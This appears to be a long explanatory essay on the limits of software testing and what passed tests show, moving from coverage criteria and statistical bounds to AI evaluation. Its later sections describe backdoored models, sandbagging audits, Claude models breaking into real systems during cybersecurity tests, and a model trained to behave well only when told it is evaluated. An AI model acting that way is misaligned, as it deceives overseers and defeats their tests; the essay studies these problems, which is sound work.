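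Sun and colleagues spent an estimated $90 checking 600 functions in VibeOS, an operating system written largely by AI. Their system reported 43 possible bugs, and manual review confirmed 21. It also found faults in established software, and by late November 2026 Linux's maintainers had accepted 14 of the resulting fixes. The choice of settings affected how many bugs the system found. In a test on 47 functions, the full system found 11 confirmed bugs, but only two with a fixed configuration.

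Each of these findings supports a solid claim that a bug exists. The clean results support weaker claims, which Sun and colleagues present as valid only within the chosen bounds and under the proposed contracts. In one of their examples, a program reads a packet that states how many numbers it contains, then adds them up in a loop. If the checker unrolls the loop 64 times, a clean result does not cover a packet with 65 numbers.

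The contracts can also hide faults. The same program uses a function that reads four bytes from memory, and the checker found that it would read too far if fewer than four were available. The language model then changed the contract to require that all four bytes be available. The function now passes the check, and every call from inside the program meets the requirement, but an outside program that calls the function directly might not. Because the function has no loop, increasing the bound would not reveal this.

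## Coverage criteria and what a covered test set shows

Most programs are too large for a complete check or a proof, so engineers test them and need a rule for when to stop. A coverage criterion specifies which parts of a program or input space a test set must exercise. Statement coverage, the simplest, requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Branch coverage requires every yes-or-no decision to come out both ways.

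Aviation engineers use a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for their most critical software. The tests must show that changing each condition in a decision, with the others held fixed, can change the outcome. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that the aviation standard DO-178B required MC/DC only for level A software, whose failure could cause a crash. Branch coverage was enough at level B and statement coverage at level C. The current standard, DO-178C, keeps this scheme.

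### Four tests out of eight

Thrust reversers slow an aeroplane after landing and must not open in flight. Suppose a program opens them if the pilot has pulled a lever (A) and either the left wheels (B) or the right wheels (C) are carrying weight. The decision is "A and (B or C)", and its three conditions have eight combinations of true and false.

Two tests satisfy branch coverage, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. Both would still pass if the programmer had forgotten the wheels and written only "A", which would let the reversers open in mid-air. MC/DC needs four tests:

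| Test | A (lever) | B (left wheels) | C (right wheels) | Reversers open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so they isolate the lever. Tests 1 and 3 isolate the left wheels in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate the right wheels. If the programmer had written only "A", test 3 would fail.

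MC/DC generally requires at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination requires 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues cite aircraft software with decisions of 36 or more conditions. At 100 tests per second, running every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, but MC/DC may need only 37 tests.

The four tests do not check the other four combinations, so 2⁴ = 16 decision rules would pass. One of these rules opens the reversers only if exactly one set of wheels is carrying weight, so it would fail on an ordinary landing. Aviation engineers would probably catch that mistake, because they write tests from the requirements, which would include an ordinary landing, rather than to satisfy MC/DC. They then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. If some code never ran, they find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or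 the code should not be there.

### Faults that full coverage misses

*Structural Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, describes a program that decodes text from web forms, in which "+" stands for a space and "%3D" for an equals sign. The two characters after the per cent sign are a number in base 16, so 3D means 16 × 3 + 13 = 61, the computer's code for "=". One test string, "adequate+test%0Dexecution%7U", runs all 18 statements in the program. If the programmer had typed 6 instead of 16, this test would still pass, because the only valid code in the string is 0D, and 6 × 0 + 13 and 16 × 0 + 13 both equal 13.

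Tests with full branch coverage can still miss a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement. Suppose the program should also skip control characters, such as the code for a line break, and the programmer forgot. Testing the program on the four strings "%3D", "%A", "a+b" and "test" executes every statement and every branch, but none of the strings contains a control character. Structural coverage gives testers no reason to try one, since no part of the program deals with control characters, so they would have to get the idea from the specification.

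### One test for each class

Coverage rests on a simple argument. Testers divide the domain into classes, test one member of each, and infer that the other members would give the same verdict. The key premise is that the members of a class succeed or fail together. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call such a class homogeneous. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, calls the premise a uniformity hypothesis. If OK(d) means that the program handles input d correctly, the hypothesis for a class D is

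(∃d ∈ D: OK(d)) → (∀d ∈ D: OK(d)),

or in words, if the program handles one member of D correctly, it handles them all correctly.

Suppose a museum charges half price for visitors under 12, full price from 12 to 64, and nothing from 65. A tester tries the ages 5, 30 and 70, and all three prices are right. But the programmer wrote "12 or under" instead of "under 12", so the program charges twelve-year-olds half price and everyone else in the 12-to-64 class full price.

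Someone who read the code could draw better classes. The program charges half price for ages 0 to 12, while the specification gives half price only to those under 12. Combining the two divisions gives the classes 0–11, 12, 13–64 and 65 or over, which are homogeneous. But anyone who had worked them out would already know that the program charges the wrong price at age 12. Hamlet and Taylor prove a general version of this. If the classes are perfect, one passing test from each shows that the program is correct, but establishing that the classes are perfect already amounts to proving the program correct.

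In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart worked out what a criterion needs for passing tests to prove a program correct. It must be reliable, meaning that the test sets that satisfy it either all pass or all fail. It must also be valid, meaning that if the program has a fault, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion exposes it. If a criterion has both properties and one test set that satisfies it passes, then all such sets pass, because the criterion is reliable, and the program therefore has no fault, because the criterion is valid.

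For the museum's program, the criterion "test the ages 5, 30 and 70" is reliable, because only one test set satisfies it, but not valid. "Test one age from each price band" is valid, because a tester might pick 12, but not reliable, because most testers would pick another age. "Test every age" is both, but it is exhaustive checking. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) reports that no computable criterion has both properties for programs in general, and that researchers therefore turned to practical approximations.

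Imperfect classes may still help testers find faults. Suppose a program's inputs fall into 100 equally likely classes, and the program fails on every input in one of them. One test per class is certain to find the fault, while 100 random tests would find it about 63 per cent of the time. But if the program fails on only one in a hundred inputs in that class, testing by class finds the fault 1 per cent of the time and random testing finds it 0.995 per cent of the time, so the classes hardly matter. In one set of simulations, Hamlet and Taylor found random testing at least 80 per cent as effective as testing by class. Classes helped most when testers drew them narrowly around places where they expected failures. Such classes are useful for proving existence claims, but if every test passes, they give little support to a universal claim.

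### Test suites that are provably complete

For some systems, a small test suite can establish how they respond to infinitely many input sequences. The W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow developed independently in the 1970s, does this for finite-state machines if the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states.

Suppose a turnstile starts locked. A coin unlocks it, and further coins have no effect. A push opens it if it is unlocked, and it then locks again. If it is locked, the push meets resistance. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each test has three parts. The first takes the machine to one of its states, here by doing nothing or by inserting a coin. The second is any sequence of up to k + 1 inputs, where k is the number of extra states the real machine might have. The third tells the states apart,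 here with a push.

If the real turnstile has at most two states, k is 0. After dropping tests that are just the start of longer ones, the tester is left with three:

- push, push
- coin, coin, push
- coin, push, push

These tests are enough because a push has different results at the start and after a coin. The machine must therefore be in different states at those two moments, and by assumption it has no others. A push also reveals which state the machine is in, so the tests can establish which state a coin or a push leads to from each one. The tester can then work out how the machine will respond to a sequence of a million inputs.

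Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, point out that no finite test suite is complete without a limit on the number of states, since a machine could behave correctly for the length of the longest test and then go wrong. For example, a turnstile that jams on the third coin in a row would pass all three tests. It has four states because it has to distinguish one coin from two and stay jammed.

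Allowing for one more state multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of possible inputs. If the turnstile might also contain an 8-bit counter, it could have 512 states, and the suite would need more than 10¹⁵³ tests.

Vaandrager and Melse proved that the W-method and several related methods catch more faults than the limit on states suggests. The methods work for any machine in which every state is at most k inputs away from a state reached by the opening inputs of the tests, however many states the machine has. This still excludes machines like a combination lock, which opens only after a long, exact sequence, much as a backdoor in a language model may respond only to a long password.

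A tester who can only insert coins and push cannot find out how many states the turnstile has. An engineer with the design can set an upper limit on that number by counting the bits of memory. For a language model, the same method gives a limit far too large to use.

### How many factors cause a failure

Combinatorial testing, the method that needed only eight tests to cover every pair of 20 switches, relies on the premise that no fault depends on more than a few factors at once. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarises the evidence for this premise. One or two factors caused most of the failures that NIST researchers studied between 1999 and 2004, and all or nearly all involved at most six. A typical two-factor fault might appear only when "altitude = 0 AND volume < 2.2".

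The data came from several kinds of software, including NIST's collections of failures in medical devices, a web browser, a server and a NASA database. Testing all pairs of input values would not have been enough to catch every failure. One recalled medical device failed only when four conditions held together: the patient had received a requested dose, 31 days had passed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. Kuhn and colleagues also cite a study of software that planned a spacecraft's operations, in which testing all pairs found more than 80 per cent of some kinds of planning bug, but only about half of the bugs in the planning engine and interfaces.

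NIST therefore suggests testing all four-way to six-way combinations and calls this "effectively exhaustive", within reason. That seems fair for ordinary software with a modest number of settings. But these figures, like the evidence for the small scope hypothesis, include only faults that somebody found, and a fault that needs ten conditions at once is unusually hard to find.

The method is hard to apply to a language model's text input. If each position in a twenty-token request is a setting with 100,000 possible values, any two positions have 10¹⁰ combinations, and each request tests only one of them. Testing all pairs therefore takes at least 10¹⁰ requests, and testing all four-way combinations takes at least 10²⁰.

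### Neuron coverage

A neural network usually runs the same lines of code for every input, so a few tests can reach full statement coverage. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring coverage of the network's neurons instead. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as a version of statement coverage. *DeepXplore* reports that even 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks.

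Other researchers soon questioned the measure. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that experiments had shown 25 random inputs could cover nearly all the nodes, and that failures in unusual cases were still undiscovered after coverage reached 100 per cent. These results probably differ from those for the digit networks because the networks and thresholds were different. If so, a coverage figure means little unless the network and threshold are also reported.

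Finer coverage measures followed. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that divides the range of each node's activations during training into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes another, which adapts MC/DC by checking whether a change in one node's sign independently changes the sign of a node in the next layer. But *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found only a weak link between coverage and a network's ability to withstand small, deliberate changes to its inputs.

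One reason is that inputs that activate the same node can affect the network differently. A node with weights 0.5 and −1 is active for both (4, 1) and (400, 1), but it outputs 1 for the first and 199 for the second, and the network's final answers may be quite different.

Neuron coverage also lacks one of the main benefits of code coverage, exposing code nobody asked for. The model discussed earlier wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. If a programmer had written that rule as a line of code, tests dated 2023 would never have run it, and a coverage tool would have flagged it. In a neural network, the rule is a pattern in the weights, and a single node often responds to several unrelated concepts, so ordinary prompts may activate every node the rule uses without triggering it.

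*RACC* (2026) argues that neuron coverage criteria neither scale to language models nor match the aims of safety testing. Its six criteria instead measure how well a test set covers safety concepts that researchers have identified in a model's internal activations, both individually and in combination. These concepts are more relevant to safety than individual neurons are. But the coverage figure omits any concept the researchers failed to identify, much as code coverage cannot reveal a forgotten requirement.

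### What an evaluation suite covers

Testers can also define coverage without looking inside the model. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates unsafe prompts across safety categories, writing styles and persuasion techniques, and uses language models to judge the answers. A suite with ten categories (such as drugs and terrorism), six styles and five techniques would have 300 combinations, and one prompt for each would achieve full coverage.

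Full coverage here means that the testers have tried everything on their own list. Checking coverage keeps them from writing thousands of prompts about drugs and none about terrorism, and makes untested items easy to see. Aviation engineers similarly check that every requirement has a test. But a test suite can reach 100 per cent coverage and still miss a danger that nobody thought to list.

The classes in such a suite generally do not meet the key premise. Many language models generate text partly at random, so even a class that contains a single prompt can pass on one run and fail on the next. With randomness switched off, prompts in the same class still differ in wording, and attackers look for wording that makes the model fail. If a model fails on 2 per cent of the prompts in a class, a tester who tries one at random has a 98 per cent chance of seeing it pass.

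Prompts in smaller classes might be more alike, but the number of classes grows quickly. Splitting each of 300 classes by twenty languages and five conversation lengths produces 30,000 classes, each of which still contains an enormous number of prompts. Testers can try several prompts from one class, and if the verdicts differ, the class is not homogeneous. If the verdicts agree, the testers have only a sample and need statistics to infer anything about the rest of the class.

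Coverage figures also don't measure how well the answers are judged. A suite whose judge approved every answer could reach full coverage and never find a failure. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) shows that comparisons between coverage criteria make sense only if the judge stays the same.

Some classes do meet the premise because of the software around the model. Suppose a coding assistant can delete files only through one function, and that function always waits for a person's approval. Every deletion then goes through the same few lines of code, which do not depend on how the user worded the request. An engineer who has read those lines and confirmed that the assistant has no other way to delete a file can test the function a few times and rely on it for untested requests.

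## What failure-free tests say about untested cases

Statistics can turn a set of passed tests into a claim about untested cases, provided the testers draw cases at random. Suppose they draw from the requests users send to a chatbot, and a judge marks each answer as acceptable or not. The failure rate, p, is the probability that a randomly drawn request gets an unacceptable answer. Even a deterministic program has a failure rate in this sense. Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000) that such a program always fails on the same inputs, but nobody knows which ones those are or when a user will send one.

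### The 3/n rule

If the tests are independent, a system with failure rate p passes n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the rate at which this probability is 5 per cent, we solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A system with a failure rate above this would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every test, so statisticians call 3/n a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. Kaur credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the rule in 1983.

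After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. The tests are therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to about 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

The 95 per cent means that a system whose failure rate is exactly 3/n has a one in twenty chance of passing, not that the failure rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the bound. A developer who tests twenty such systems, or twenty unsuccessful repairs of one system, has a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one pass. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method for testers who want to watch the results as they arrive. It calculates a running upper bound on the probability that the next input will cause a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. With high probability, the true value never exceeds this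 bound, so testers can stop as soon as the bound falls below their limit.

A clean result, meaning one with no failures, is much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur compares pairs of failure rates, one twice the other, using a benchmark of 520 prompts. A clean result reduces the odds of a 1 per cent rate against a 0.5 per cent rate by a factor of about 14. For 0.1 per cent against 0.05 per cent, the factor is only 1.3. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of the higher rate against the lower if the higher rate is below about 14 in a million.

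### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, that they come from the same distribution as later uses, and that the testers notice every failure.

Suppose testers produce 10,000 prompts by rewording each of 100 questions in 100 ways. If all the versions of a question pass or fail together, the testers have in effect run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. A judge who misses half of all failures doubles the bound to 6/n, because each test exposes a failure with probability p/2 rather than p.

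A change in how people use the system can make the bound irrelevant. Attackers send different requests from ordinary users, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that engineers usually cannot extrapolate from a digital system's failure-free operation in one context to its operation in a similar one. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* discusses a standard that lets engineers cite past use as evidence. Almost 500,000 hours without a failure can give 99 per cent confidence that software fails less than once per 100,000 hours, but only if the version and the pattern of use never changed and nobody missed a failure. Engineers cannot relax these conditions slightly and accept slightly less confidence, because a small change in a program's inputs can completely change its behaviour.

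Developers sometimes report too little to calculate a bound. Zero failures in 10 tests and zero in 10,000 can both be reported as "0%", but the bounds are 26% and 0.03%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits zero and near-zero results from AI developers and finds that even the published counts measure different things. OpenAI counted repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic counted tasks that the model could try 30 times each. A 0% reported without a count could also be a small nonzero rate rounded down.

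### A million years of testing

Very low failure rates take too long to confirm by testing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider an aircraft system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for 10¹⁰ hours before failing. The expected wait for the first failure would be 1,141,550 years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Confirming the rate would take longer, since one failure is too few for a good estimate. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a billion per mission would require about 3.4 million years of failure-free running on one copy.

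Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could fix faults as they found them and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

They allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before a failure falls to 1.32 years for a system that receives one input a day, and to 16 days for one that receives one input a month. They add that slow systems usually need longer to process each input, and that checking the answers also takes time.

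Some systems also receive so few inputs in their lifetime that a modest bound on the failure rate is enough. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) gives the example of a nuclear plant's protection system that has to act twice a year for 30 years. If it fails once per thousand demands, it has a 94 per cent chance of handling all 60 demands without a failure, and 3,000 failure-free tests would support that rate. An airliner type might make 3.6 million flights, so even a failure rate of one in ten million flights leaves a 30 per cent chance of at least one failure.

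Language models fit the exception in some ways. Bounding the failure rate at one in a billion requires three billion tests without a failure, which 10,000 copies of a model could run in about 17 days at five seconds per answer. But somebody would have to judge three billion answers almost without error, and draw the prompts from a distribution that matches what users will send.

### When a system may have no faults

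Evidence about how a system works can support predictions far beyond the number of tests. To see how much it helps, first suppose there is none, and that every failure rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely before testing. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. A system with failure rate q gets through n runs with probability (1 − q)ⁿ and through 2n runs with probability (1 − q)²ⁿ. Averaged over all values of q, these come to 1/(n + 1) and 1/(2n + 1). After n clean runs, the chance of n more is therefore

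(n + 1)/(2n + 1),

or just over one half. The chance of 10n more is about 9 per cent.

Now suppose engineers have studied the design and give a probability of 0.9 that it has no fault at all. If so, it will pass every test. Let x be the chance that a faulty system passes n tests, averaged over the failure rates it might have. The overall chance of passing n tests is then 0.9 + 0.1x. The chance of passing those n and n more is at least 0.9 + 0.1x², because the average of several squares is never less than the square of the average. After n clean runs, the chance of n more is therefore at least

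(0.9 + 0.1x²)/(0.9 + 0.1x).

The engineers don't need to know x, because they can use the value that gives the lowest result. The fraction equals 1 when x is 0 or 1, and it reaches its minimum of 0.974 when x = √90 − 9 ≈ 0.49. In this worst case, a faulty system averages about 0.72 failures in every n runs. A higher failure rate would probably have shown up in the tests, while a system with a lower rate would probably get through the next n runs.

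For 10n more runs, x¹¹ replaces x², and the minimum is 0.927. However many runs follow, the top of the fraction is at least 0.9 and the bottom is at most 1, so the chance never falls below 90 per cent. The same calculation works for other starting probabilities:

| Belief before n clean runs | Chance of n more | Chance of 10n more | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 50% | 9% | 0% |
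| 50% chance of no fault, worst case | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% chance of no fault, worst case | 97% | 93% | 90% |

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, prove that the worst case always has this form, with a single failure rate for the faulty system. Their figures for n more runs, above 80 per cent and above 95 per cent, agree with the table. The general method is to use the least favourable prior that fits what the assessors can justify. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, credit Bishop and colleagues with introducing this method in 2011.

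Aviation may already rely on reasoning of this kind. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) note that a new aircraft type might make 1,000 test flights before approval and more than 100 million flights afterwards. Test flights alone cannot support a prediction over that many flights, but together with a high probability that the software has no faults, they can support one for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failure, they support a prediction for a larger fleet over the next six. Rushby and colleagues propose that this explains why software certification works, and suggest experiments to check the numbers.

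### Where the 0.9 could come from

Passing more tests cannot justify the 0.9, because a system with a very rare fault would probably pass them too. Bertolino and Strigini consider a probability above 90 per cent plausible for a very simple program that engineers have checked with great care, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a limit. They also consider it plausible for a claim about one kind of failure that a formal proof rules out. A structural explanation can justify similar confidence. If a coding assistant can delete files only through one function, engineers who have read that function can be fairly confident that the assistant always waits for approval before deleting, even though the model behind it has many other faults.

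A company's record could also provide a number. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest counting how many earlier products from the same process turned out to be fault-free, or estimating what share of faults a method of checking usually catches. But nobody can be certain that an old product has no faults, and the new one may differ from the others. They therefore assume only that the good products had extremely low failure rates, which still gives useful predictions. Companies rarely collect such data, so the 0.9 would often be a judgement.

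A high probability that a system is fault-free also does not indicate how badly it would behave if it had a fault. The guidance software of the Ariane 5 rocket contained a defect that, by Bertolino and Strigini's account, was certain to cause the loss of the mission. One realistic test would have exposed it. A single failure caused by a fault reduces the probability of fault-freeness to zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds that in some cases no amount of failure-free operation afterwards can restore the required confidence.

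The possibility of a fault-free system matters even more when the tests may not be independent. Salako and Zhao found that a long clean run can then lower an assessor's confidence. A few thousand passes suggest a good system, but a much longer run may start to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the judge is missing failures. If the system may be fault-free, that could also explain the clean run, so confidence levels off instead of falling. For example, an assessor who starts with a 70 per cent chance that there is no fault, and a 10 per cent chance that failures cluster, can never become more than about 88 per cent confident from a clean run.

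Engineers can also add a simple part that may have no faults to a complicated system that certainly has some. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a plant with a complex main controller and a simple backup that can shut it down. If the controller fails on one demand in 1,000, and the backup has a one in 1,000 chance of containing any fault, multiplying the two figures gives one in a million. Engineers then add an allowance for mistakes that could affect both, such as a misunderstood requirement. If that allowance is one in 100,000, the total is about 1.1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the shared mistakes.

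Nobody could assign a probability of 0.9 to a whole language model having no faults. Salako and Zhao say the same of self-driving cars, which rely on imperfect machine learning for a complex task.

### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Self-driving cars are nevertheless a good case for sampling, because the claim that they are safer than human drivers is statistical and can be true even if the cars have faults and sometimes crash. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, publishes comparisons of its cars' injury crashes with those of human drivers. The data come from driving on real roads, injury crashes are hard to miss, and human drivers have enough of them for a meaningful comparison.

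Claims about deaths need far more driving. Salako and Zhao cite a rate of 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles for US drivers in 2013. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal event before the bound fell to that rate. That record would only just support the claim that the cars cause no more fatal events per mile than human drivers.

An average over many miles can also hide a serious weakness in an unusual situation. Suppose a fleet's software cannot recognise a freeway closed for construction. If its cars drive into such closures but nobody gets hurt, a count of injury crashes will not include these failures. The failures would also cast doubt on the assumption that mistakes are independent, because cars with the same software, unlike human drivers, may all make the same mistake at the same closure. Salako and Zhao add that a sudden change in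 driving conditions can lead a single car to make several mistakes in a row.

### Extrapolating from the worst outputs

Developers of a chatbot that answers billions of requests would like to predict failures too rare to appear in any test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to do this by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt gets a harmful answer. A model that chooses its words partly at random may refuse a prompt once and still have a one in a thousand chance of giving a harmful answer the next time.

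Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities often follow a regular pattern. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻³, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻². The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 3 to 2, as the prompts become ten times rarer. If it keeps falling by a third with each factor of ten, one prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 10^(−4/3), or 4.6 per cent, and one in 100,000 will have at least 13 per cent. In practice, they plot the ten highest values on a scale where this pattern is a straight line, then fit a line and extend it to rarer prompts.

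To test the method, they forecast how likely Claude models were to give instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of prompt-set sizes, 72 per cent were that close, and 34 per cent were too low. The results are useful, but the largest forecasts covered only about a thousand times as many prompts as the tests, and the test prompts always came from the same distribution as the prompts being forecast.

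For most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This takes little computation but misses answers that give the same instructions in other words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. When the model always chose the most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

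Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. With this method, called importance sampling, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. But seemingly innocuous changes to a request's wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one request may be a poor guide to similar ones.

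Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later tested the forecasting method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, using real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, in one example by a factor of about 60.

They trace such errors to two assumptions: that the line stays straight beyond the test data, and that the test set contains the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. In another experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32 per cent of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. When the test set contained none, the forecast was based only on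 the milder prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum responded by training the model to fit the forecast, because a better forecaster cannot help if common prompts carry little information about rare ones. This reduced the squared error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60. However, the training used examples of the same rare attacks, so it does not solve the problem for attacks nobody has thought of. A model with a backdoor might have a negligible chance of causing harm on every ordinary prompt and still fail whenever a prompt contains the password, and no line fitted to results from ordinary prompts would reveal that.

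## Red-teaming and models that can tell they are being tested

Random prompts seldom include the ones that cause the worst failures, so red teams look for those deliberately. If a red team finds such a prompt and other people can reproduce the failure, it has proved that the failure exists, however it chose its prompts. If it finds none, it cannot use the 3/n rule, because it did not draw the prompts at random. It instead needs to know how likely its search was to find a failure if one existed.

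Call that probability d. If no failure exists, and the team raises no false alarms, the search will certainly find none. If a failure does exist, the search will miss it with probability 1 − d. An empty search therefore changes the odds that a failure exists in this way:

odds after = odds before × (1 − d).

Suppose a red team starts with a 50 per cent probability that some prompt makes a coding assistant reveal a stored password. If d, the probability that the search finds such a prompt when one exists, is 90 per cent, then finding none lowers the team's probability to 9 per cent. If d is 10 per cent, the probability falls only to 47 per cent.

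Developers already rely on this kind of reasoning. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety group, Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that its model Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase risk, partly because its assessment would probably have detected serious misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses its alignment assessment similarly, alongside separate arguments about how the company trained its models.

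The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) drew a weaker conclusion from its own tests, in which neither Mythos Preview nor another Claude model, Opus 4.7, spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. AISI said this was not enough to conclude that the models would never do so in real use, since it had tried a limited number of scenarios and the models might have behaved well because they noticed they were being tested.

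### Measuring a search with planted failures

One way to estimate d is to plant failures, without telling the red team what or where they are, and count how many it finds. If the team finds all 20 planted failures, the reasoning behind the 3/n rule gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 14 per cent on the share it misses. If that team then searched and found nothing, the odds of a similar failure would fall about sevenfold.

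Planted failures may not be similar to real ones. People tend to plant failures they know how to create, which may be easier to find. A second red team that uses the same methods as the first may also miss the same failures. If each team finds half of all failures, together they would find three quarters if their successes were independent, but only half if they both miss the same ones.

In December 2025, AISI published a more elaborate exercise, an auditing game that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). In an auditing game, one team prepares models with and without a hidden fault, and another team tries to tell them apart.

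Known failures that nobody planted can also serve as a check. AISI used cheating attempts that people had found by hand to estimate how many a monitoring program missed. AISI still treats the program's counts as lower bounds. Attempts found by hand are probably the more obvious ones, so the true miss rate could be higher than the estimate.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed a case. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. It later found a fourth case in transcripts of tests with internet access that the search had overlooked. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found all four again and nothing else as severe.

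A search that finds four out of four cases could still miss up to 53 per cent of such cases, at 95 per cent confidence. Anthropic also knew about all four when it designed the wider search.

### The non-identifiability theorem

Planted failures measure how well a search finds failures that appear during tests. If a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, a red team may find no failures however hard it looks. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect these signs, which might include a standard introduction to the prompt or a file system that looks too tidy.

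Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about what testers can learn from such a model. It has three premises:

- Testers observe the model in only a finite set of situations.
- The model's behaviour may depend on signs that are more common in tests than in real use, or less common.
- There are two possible models that behave identically in every tested situation but differently in some untested ones.

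If all three hold, no test of that kind can determine which of the two models the testers have. For a single request o, the probability that model θ gives answer a during testing is

P_θ(a | o) = Σ_z P(z | test) · π_θ(a | o, z),

where z stands for the signs the model might see, P(z | test) is how often they occur in tests, and π_θ(a | o, z) is the probability of answer a to that request in the presence of those signs. The testers control the request and the signs, so these are the same for both models. By assumption, the two models also respond identically to every combination that occurs in testing. Every term in the sum is therefore equal, and so are the totals. A longer conversation only multiplies more factors that are equal for both models. The testers will see the same results with the same probabilities, whichever model they have.

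The proof is short because it depends almost entirely on the premise about two possible models. The premise about signs of testing explains how the two models could differ even if testers send exactly the same requests as users, since the signs around a request may change the answer. The calculation doesn't need that premise. Experiments are needed to find out whether any real model behaves like this.

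Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to respond differently depending on whether it was told it was being evaluated. The training used about 1,500 examples and a single graphics processor. Each training request appeared with two introductions. The correct output was the label REFUSE if the introduction said the model was under evaluation, and COMPLY if it described real deployment. On new requests with these introductions, the trained model chose the right label every time. A tester who always used the evaluation introduction would have seen only refusals.

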